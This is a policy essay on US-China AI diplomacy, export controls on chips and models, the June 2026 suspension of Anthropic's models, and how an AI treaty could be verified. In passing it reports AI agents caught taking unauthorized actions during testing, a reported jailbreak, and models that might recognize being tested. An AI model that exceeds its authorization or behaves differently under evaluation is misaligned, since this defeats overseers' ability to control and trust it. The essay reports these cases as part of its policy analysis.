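### How the controls could prevent an agreement

Chinese officials have good reason to think the US wants to keep China behind. Tang says the ban on the best chips is meant to maintain an edge over China in AI. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a larger effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, including for civilian purposes. If the US stays ahead and then asks both countries to slow down equally, China may see agreeing as a promise to remain in second place.

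The controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to count the chips in Chinese data centers, and some of those chips may be there illegally. China would have to choose between hiding them, which would break the agreement, and declaring them, which would show the US how its controls had failed and which suppliers to punish. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date could solve this problem, but the US would have to offer it before inspections began.

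Another drawback of export controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Chinese chip designers gain customers when the US blocks sales by Nvidia, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. As this industry grows, the US becomes less able to slow China down or to offer it something it can't make itself.

The controls are only partly responsible for this. China had made chip production a national goal by 2015, years before they began, and in 2026 it limited imports of chips that the US was willing to sell. Lifting the controls probably wouldn't persuade China to rely on Nvidia again. How much China's growing chip industry matters depends on when AI becomes most dangerous. If Amodei is right that a swarm could take over the internet by September 2027, China has little time to replace the equipment it can't buy, though it would have a much better chance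 of doing so over ten years.

### How much damage to diplomacy is worth a longer lead?

An invented example can show what the two sides disagree about. Without controls, the American lead allows a slowdown of 6 months, and with controls it allows 12. An agreement with China would allow 36 months, because neither country would have to worry about the other overtaking it. Without controls, the chance of reaching such an agreement is 40%. The expected slowdown without controls is then:

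40% × 36 + 60% × 6 = 18 months

With controls, American developers still get 12 months if the talks fail, but the chance of an agreement may be lower. If that chance is *p*, the expected slowdown in months is:

*p* × 36 + (1 − *p*) × 12 = 12 + 24*p*

This comes to 18 months when *p* is 25%. The controls therefore lengthen the expected slowdown only if the chance of an agreement stays above 25%, a drop of less than 15 percentage points. If they reduced the chance to 10%, the expected slowdown would fall to 14.4 months, and the US would do better with diplomacy alone. Under the definitions, the controls would then undermine diplomacy. If the chance falls but stays between 25% and 40%, the controls make diplomacy less likely to succeed but still lengthen the expected slowdown. If they work as leverage and raise the chance to 50%, the expected slowdown is 24 months.

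The limit of 25% depends on the other numbers.

| Change to the example | Lowest chance of agreement at which controls break even |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Controls extend the possible slowdown to 8 months, not 12 | 36% |
| Without an agreement, American developers use only half their lead | 34% |
| The chance of agreement without controls is 60% | 50% |
| The chance of agreement without controls is 20% | 0% |

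Someone who thought the chance of an agreement was only 20% without controls could support them even if they made an agreement impossible. Someone who put the chance at 60% should oppose the controls if they lowered that chance by more than 10 percentage points. So two people can agree on every fact about chips and still disagree about the controls, because they differ on what China would accept. The decision depends on how the chance of an agreement with controls compares with the chance without them.

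An average also doesn't account for how much time safety research needs. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If one year is enough, the controls guarantee it in this example, while the chance of getting it without them is only 40%. If two years are necessary, only an agreement can provide them, and the controls do harm if they reduce the chance of an agreement by even one percentage point.

### What China said and what it agreed to

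Amodei's September essay gave China an unusually clear statement of the combined strategy. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry responded that the essay confirmed an American drive for "technological hegemony". The November rule did much of what Amodei wanted on remote access, although Congress had been considering the idea since 2025.

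The state-run newspaper Global Times also published criticism of it from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while calling for restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

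These reactions are evidence that the controls make cooperation harder, but only weak evidence of how much harder. The commerce ministry deals with the chip trade, so it has a reason to complain about chip controls whatever China thinks about AI safety. Complaining in public also has little downside for China and may improve its position in later talks. And the ministry was responding to a chief executive who can't make an offer on behalf of the United States.

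The Chinese government's actions later that month are more informative. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should make use of their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that people must keep control of AI, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their May summit in Beijing had produced much less. The leaders discussed guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

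The channel could be valuable even if the two countries never agree to slow down. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. Both countries benefit from avoiding such a mistake, and neither has to slow down or trust the other's promises about training.

That is also why the channel provides little evidence about the chance in the example. An agreement to slow down for three years would require inspections and large commercial sacrifices, and a government could sincerely want a hotline but have no intention of accepting them.

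The US had also relaxed its controls by the time of the September agreement. BIS had been approving H200 sales since the previous winter, so China's willingness to talk may partly reflect the hope of more sales. The agreement shows that cooperation on AI is possible under some chip controls, but not how China will respond to the tighter controls that followed.

### What November produced

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither topic appeared in China's public summary of the September agreement.

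EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had also not announced who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Without a shared reporting threshold, a government that hears nothing can't tell whether nothing has happened or the other side thought the incident too minor to report. The two sides even use different names for the talks, which China calls the AI Dialogue and the White House prefers to call "Super Intelligence".

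BIS filed its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting was still friendly. Yang and Wang (2026) report in Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Trump named superintelligence as one of the areas where he wanted more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their whole relationship. The report mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue and no rules for the incident channel.

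Trump went a little further in an interview with NBC, saying that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed superintelligence. So the November meeting produced a shared statement of concern but left the practical questions about the channel open.

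AI safety also competed with trade for attention. Before the meeting, US officials said it would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The consultant George Chen said that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that starting with something easy can build trust (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

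The new rule didn't stop the leaders from talking, but its later effects could be worse. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's decision to compete with China.

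A trade dispute could halt the AI safety talks. The first AI dialogue took place in September as part of regular US-China trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China has suspended security talks over other disputes before, including nuclear weapons talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. An incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, so it should have its own staff and keep working when the trade talks stop. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also sped up work on military crisis communications, and the incident channel might be better placed there.

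The channel also depends on another layer, domestic incident reporting, because American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they know about. State reporting laws might not have required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. A broader domestic reporting duty would make the channel more useful.

On premise 5, the chip controls look better than competition law, where nobody was responsible for resolving the conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also set out the American aims for the AI dialogue. The Treasury could therefore weigh the controls against the talks, but it is unclear whether it does. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that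 officials in Beijing attribute the new curbs to divisions inside the administration, and people who believe that are unlikely to see the curbs as part of a bargaining plan.

### Trading the controls for an agreement

The controls could make an agreement more likely if the US were willing to trade them for one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a trade of this kind in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They don't expect China to accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so they want the US to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get an agreement that binds both countries.

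Amodei's plan, by contrast, keeps the controls in place. They may still extend the American lead, but they give China a reason to make concessions only if it expects the controls to be lifted in return.

Australia's reserve quotas for ozone-damaging chemicals worked on this principle, because industry could avoid them by meeting its targets. With chips, the US has already imposed most of the penalty. It could still threaten tighter controls, or ease the existing ones in stages, for example by licensing more computing power each time inspectors confirmed that China had kept to a limit on training. China would want a similar assurance about American training, since Goldstein and Salib's agreement is supposed to be mutual.

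Analysts at Chatham House, a British research institute, doubt that chips are a good bargaining tool, and events in 2026 support their view. When the US allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited how many its companies could import, so it is unlikely to concede much for permission to buy more. But Garcia Herrero thinks it is very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Both views can be right if China cares more about avoiding new restrictions, or about equipment and remote access, than about buying a particular chip.

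The US could take back some of its possible offers more easily than others. An ASML machine could produce chips for many years after an agreement had collapsed, and it would help China become self-sufficient. A chip loses its value sooner, but the buyer keeps it. Rented computing power is the safest to offer, because the data center can cut off the customer the same day. The November rule requires licenses for such access, and American officials could grant them in exchange for limits on training. BIS, however, presents the rule only as a way to close a gap in its controls.

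China has leverage of its own. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. If the US relaxes its chip controls to keep getting these minerals, it can't use the same concession to get a safety agreement.

An American president might not be able to deliver the relief either. Tang reports that some senators want Congress to review licenses for selling advanced chips to China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats were signaling a push for stricter controls once the new Congress takes office in January. A stronger role for Congress would make the threat of controls more credible but a promise to lift them less credible. One remedy would be a law stating in advance what China must do to have each restriction removed.

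Such a law would also address China's complaint about being kept permanently in second place. Whether the US would accept it determines whether the conflict between controls and diplomacy comes from the design of the controls or from their purpose. If the controls are meant to gain time for safety, the US can lift them once a verified agreement provides that time. If they are meant to keep China behind, no agreement that China would accept can replace them, and the two layers will continue to conflict.

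### Research that the two countries could share

Some cooperation can start before that question is answered. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share at low risk, considering whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It found that shared protocols and methods for verifying what AI developers are doing may be suitable areas.

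A common protocol for AI incidents would be a natural place to start, because the new channel needs one. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries still lack shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two governments could agree, for example, to report any case in which an AI agent breaks into a system in the other country, and to send the time, the affected network and a contact person within a few hours. Sharing these details would not help anyone train a better model. The governments could then test the arrangement with a simulated incident.

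Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models would need more care. General advice on how to keep a model from recognizing a test could help both countries without revealing much. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon is riskier to share, because the questions and correct answers may themselves be dangerous. A test that exposes a weakness in one country's models could also help the other attack them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

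Research on verification would contribute most to an agreement. Engineers from both countries could try to design a device that shows how much computing power a data center is using for training without revealing the model or the data. Each side would have to inspect the design and try to defeat it, since neither would trust a device that only the other had tested. The engineers could work with old chips that both countries already have, so the US wouldn't need to relax its export controls first.

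## National security framing and global agreements

Engineers from rival countries can work together on verification only if their governments let them, which depends partly on how officials think about AI. Officials in Washington and London increasingly treat AI as a national security issue. If this makes international agreements harder to reach, the national layer is undermining the international one.

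### Shared dangers and contests

National security framing treats AI chiefly as a matter of state power, and officials can recognize a security risk without adopting it. A model that can break into a power company's network is a security risk whatever officials call it. Officials who see this as a shared danger will want every developer in the world to have good safeguards, because an attack could come through anyone's model, while those who see a contest between countries will want their own to have the model and its rivals to go without.

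To test whether officials see a risk as shared, we can ask if they would be glad to see a rival become safer. Even bitter rivals can see a risk this way. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevented unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons. Americans were also safer if no Soviet officer could fire a missile without permission.

Scholars of international relations call the move into security politics securitisation, an idea that Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others developed in the 1990s. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority presents it as a threat to survival, real or imaginary, and an audience accepts this as grounds for exceptional measures. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, applies the idea to AI and emphasizes that fewer people then make the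 decisions, with less debate, disclosure and oversight than usual. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects that a few people are deciding who may use the models, on terms that nobody else can see.

Advocates of containment bear some responsibility for this. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Two months later, the US government cited similar fears when it restricted Anthropic's models far more severely. People who warn of an existential threat can't control which exceptional measures a government takes in response.

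### How the framing could crowd out agreements

The argument that national security framing prevents agreements has four steps:

1. Officials who see AI as a security matter take decisions about it away from legislatures and regulators and give them to a small group.
2. This group keeps its information and criteria secret.
3. It judges success by the country's advantage over its rivals.
4. The government then has less room for agreements that would bind its own side too.

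Secrecy hinders global agreements because countries can't adopt a common threshold for dangerous models if one of them won't reveal its own. A focus on relative advantage could do more damage. Suppose a hypothetical agreement would cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 4% to 2% for everyone, but shrink the American lead in AI from six months to three. An official responsible for preventing catastrophes would sign it, but one responsible for maintaining the lead would refuse, even though signing would halve the risk to Americans.

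### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards, was limited to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving any foreign national access to either model.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company couldn't check its customers' nationality, it shut both models down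 for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the US had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it.

Anthropic played down the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), saying it consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical details to check this account against. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had confirmed the Amazon findings.

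The legal basis was unusual. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a license. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

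Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules on "deemed exports", an American who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US has exported it. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, and the Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rules exclude the compiled form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June.

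By then the government had already begun to ease its controls. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

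These events only partly fit the first step of the crowding-out argument. Decisions moved to a small group, but its best-known members ran the Treasury and Commerce departments, which are mainly economic. Security may also have been a pretext. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. If a feud caused the order, the order is weaker evidence of how officials who sincerely fear AI would behave. It would still show how easily a government can use security powers once people accept AI as a security matter.

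The episode is also encouraging in one respect. Suleyman wants societies to be able to shut a technology down, and here a government got a company to withdraw two of the world's most capable models within hours. That worked because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and it would have achieved nothing against a model whose weights anyone could download.

### A licensing system without a published rule

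Ten days before the order, President Trump had issued a separate executive order asking AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. It called this voluntary and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, but after Anthropic's experience, other companies had good reason to agree. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

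Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The center is a left-leaning think tank that distrusts Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar criticism, describing the order as an involuntary approval system in disguise. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) found that the administration had begun deciding which organizations could use the newest models. It also reported that a White House official denied giving approvals.

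The government completed its testing framework in early August, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to publish it. Some of the contents leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities but exempts American models whose weights are open to the public.

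That exemption is hard to justify as a safety measure. An official worried mainly about shared danger would want to examine open models at least as carefully, since nobody can recall them after release. Officials may have judged that American open models weren't yet capable enough to matter. They may also have wanted to avoid slowing down American alternatives to the popular Chinese open models. If so, they put advantage ahead of safety, as expected from the third step of the argument.

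The secrecy makes the framework less useful to everybody else. According to RUSI, the June order left the threshold for covered models to a classified process, so a foreign government can't tell whether a new model has crossed it. The EU's AI Office can also demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, but its powers are published in the AI Act. A government can therefore examine models for dangerous abilities without hiding the rules. It can keep the test questions secret, so that developers don't train on them, and still publish who must take the test and what happens if a model fails.

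In practice, all this strengthened national control, since both leading companies now clear major releases with Washington. But that control depends on the companies' reluctance to annoy the administration. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no statute behind it. A new president could drop the arrangement or use it to reward friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Outsiders could not check for such favoritism because the criteria are secret.

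Several critics want to keep the power but give it a proper legal form. Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers proportionate to the danger and safeguards against capture by industry. While complying with the order, Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block unsafe models but asked for a transparent process based on technical facts.

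### What the order cost allies

The order made no exception for allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the organizations that lost access. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, could not use the model for 18 days.

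The shutdown did modest damage in the short run. A week into it, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) correctly predicted that access would return and argued that most European users could manage with other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cyber defence was the main exception, since Mythos helps defenders find flaws before attackers do.

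The loss of trust could last longer. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry recalls that President Obama tried to reassure Americans by saying the surveillance didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. Reforms followed, but European courts have since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the US. Kerry thinks the June order sent allies a similar message, that Washington regards them as potential adversaries.

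Some of the evidence for a global backlash is weaker than it looks. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised that no government could take it away. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the order can at most have influenced the timing and the advertising. Many of the 135 government-funded AI projects that Kerry counts in 46 countries must also have begun before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser also overstate how many engineers the order affected. They conclude that it locked most engineers at leading American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad, but it did not apply to immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents.

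If more countries build frontier models, a future treaty will have to bind more developers, and inspectors will have more data centers to visit. But the shock could also help middle powers act together. AI Frontiers suggests that they agree on common tests and incident monitoring, and notes that some of them have leverage because they hold choke points in the chip supply chain.

The most serious harm to containment may have come in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute. Comparable American organizations did get access. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not be able to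 test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers the institute more capable overall than its American counterpart, so its exclusion would remove one of the best independent checks on these models.

It isn't certain that the American government was responsible. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the secret framework forbids companies to share models with foreign governments. If it does, the US strengthened its own testing by shutting out foreign testers. That would raise risk wherever the British testers would have caught something the Americans missed.

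Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that Britain's institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A British law could require testing before a model goes on sale in the country. This would protect the institute if a company stopped cooperating by choice, but not if an American order forbade the company to cooperate. The company could then be unable to obey one government without breaking the other's law.

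### From safety to security

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its subjects ranged from chemical weapons and loss of control to misinformation and bias (Meyer, 2025). In February 2025, before its access changed, it was renamed the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would no longer work on bias or free speech. It kept working on the subjects that matter most to containment. In August 2026, its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the laboratory. The security label may also have helped the institute keep its budget and attract officials' attention.

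The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Lutnick complained at the time that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later he cited national security to withdraw two models, so officials evidently use this framing only when it is useful.

American diplomacy followed a similar course. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the US and China signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to criticize excessive regulation, while Britain complained that the text didn't deal adequately with national security. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert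 centralized control over AI. At India's summit in February 2026, Kerry reports, Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy, an offer that became harder to believe after June.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) appeared days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. It describes a US administration that prefers deals with one partner at a time to inclusive decision-making, and argues that global rules won't work without the US and its companies.

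National security framing explains only part of this record. Vance's objection in Paris was mainly economic, and a government that did not fear China could still dislike the UN. The framing also has not stopped the US from negotiating with its main rival, since Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The fourth step of the crowding-out argument is therefore too strong. So far, American diplomacy has moved from global forums to bilateral talks, which may suit containment reasonably well while most frontier developers are American or Chinese. However, other countries would have no say in those talks and would still bear the consequences of a failure.

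Britain is again seeking a global agreement. On 30 November 2026, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. This approach treats AI as a shared danger, and the G20 includes the US, China and Russia. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them could weaken the text. Burnham would also be asking other countries to accept independent checks while Britain's own testers were losing access. He has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a law giving the institute the right to test models would make his request more credible.

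Autonomous weapons are a harder test because they are plainly a security matter. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Nine days after the agreement, an internal Pentagon memo set a target of October 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The security framing did not prevent negotiations, but the military powers used the talks to preserve their freedom of action, and they may field large autonomous forces before any rule applies to them.

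### When fear produced treaties

Defenders of a security framing can point out that fear of war has produced some of the most demanding agreements in history. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the US and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 they limited their missiles and missile defences. Security officials took part in these negotiations and helped persuade skeptics that the agreements were safe, which an environment ministry could hardly have done.

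Secrecy didn't prevent these agreements either. The 1972 treaties relied on "national technical means", a phrase that covered spy satellites whose existence the US government did not officially admit until 1978. Each side could count the other's missile silos from space without asking permission or revealing how well its cameras worked.

Fear alone had not been enough to produce an agreement, however. In 1946 the US, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its weapons after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused to be inspected while the Americans kept their monopoly, and later built its own bomb. The superpowers agreed to limit their arsenals only when neither could expect to win a nuclear war and each could monitor the other.

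AI in 2026 resembles both periods in some ways. The American lead is real but short, and China fears being kept in second place, as Moscow did in 1946. Both countries could suffer badly from a loss of control, which gives them a common interest even without parity. But satellites can't detect what a computer chip is calculating, so the two countries would have to show each other things that they can't discover by themselves. This makes secrecy a bigger obstacle than it was in 1972.

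### Two treaties and their supplier groups

Controls on nuclear and biological weapons are a closer comparison for chip and model controls. In both cases, governments combined a global treaty with an agreement among a smaller group of exporters on what not to sell.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 |
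| Promise to members | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Exchange of biological technology for peaceful purposes |
| Exporters' group | Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 test | Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, and later extended to biology |
| Inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency | None |
| Main grievance | Exporters withhold technology that the treaty promises | The same |

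The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate on disarmament. All other members give them up and accept inspections, and in return gain a right to civilian nuclear technology. India did not sign, and in 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then began to coordinate their conditions of sale, and in 1992 they agreed to require most buyers to place all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. This gave countries outside the treaty a commercial reason to accept inspectors.

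The same controls caused lasting resentment among many developing countries, which came to see the exporters as a cartel that decides which of the treaty's promises to honor. In 2008 the group, at American urging, exempted India from the inspection requirement, although India had neither joined the treaty nor given up its weapons. Countries that had joined the treaty and kept its terms saw India get the trade without doing either. The controls also failed to stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who ran a smuggling network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

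The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much harder it is to enforce a global agreement without inspectors. The Soviet Union ratified it and secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years afterwards. Export controls on pathogens and equipment were one of the few practical barriers left, and countries such as Iran and Cuba complained that these controls broke the treaty's promise of peaceful exchange.

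Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections, and in 2001 the US rejected the draft. American officials argued that visits would put national security and trade secrets at risk without catching cheats, and they worried that the text would weaken export controls. This is probably the best historical support for the crowding-out argument, because a government chose to protect its own secrets and its suppliers' group over accepting inspections for every country. But the objection that inspections would miss cheats was serious, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive.

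The grievances weakened the nuclear treaty but did not destroy it, and the combination of treaty and controls has worked better than people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty and the controls probably both helped, as did American alliances, which gave countries like Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. Nobody can separate these effects well enough to say whether the treaty and the controls reinforced each other or merely overlapped.

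The US restricted AI chips and then models before any treaty existed, whereas nuclear exporters tightened their rules after promising other countries something in return. Other countries therefore have a grievance over AI and no bargain to offset it. A future agreement could offer one, for example by guaranteeing members early access to the models they need for cyber defence. After June 2026, members would want that guarantee to rest on more than an American president's word.

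### Verifying an AI treaty

The most detailed proposal for a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to be lethal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

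The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are strict enough that the ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. California's SB 53, by comparison, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the ban would begin.

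Inspectors would enforce the limits by keeping track of the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

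A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip manages about 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 chips manage 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with 1,600 chips could reach 10^24 in about a week, but that many chips would be much harder to hide because they use a lot of electricity and cost around $50 million.

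Like nuclear weapons, AI requires scarce and expensive equipment from a few suppliers. But AI is harder to contain, because a thief who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as he likes, which is impossible with uranium, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Keeping a model closed also withholds its abilities from others only briefly. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Better training methods would let developers build more dangerous models within the same limit, so the coalition would also have to restrict some research, which needs no large building and leaves few traces.

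Monitoring the work inside a data center is more like monitoring biology than nuclear physics, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that reveal which kind of work a chip is doing. Until those exist, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to data centers.

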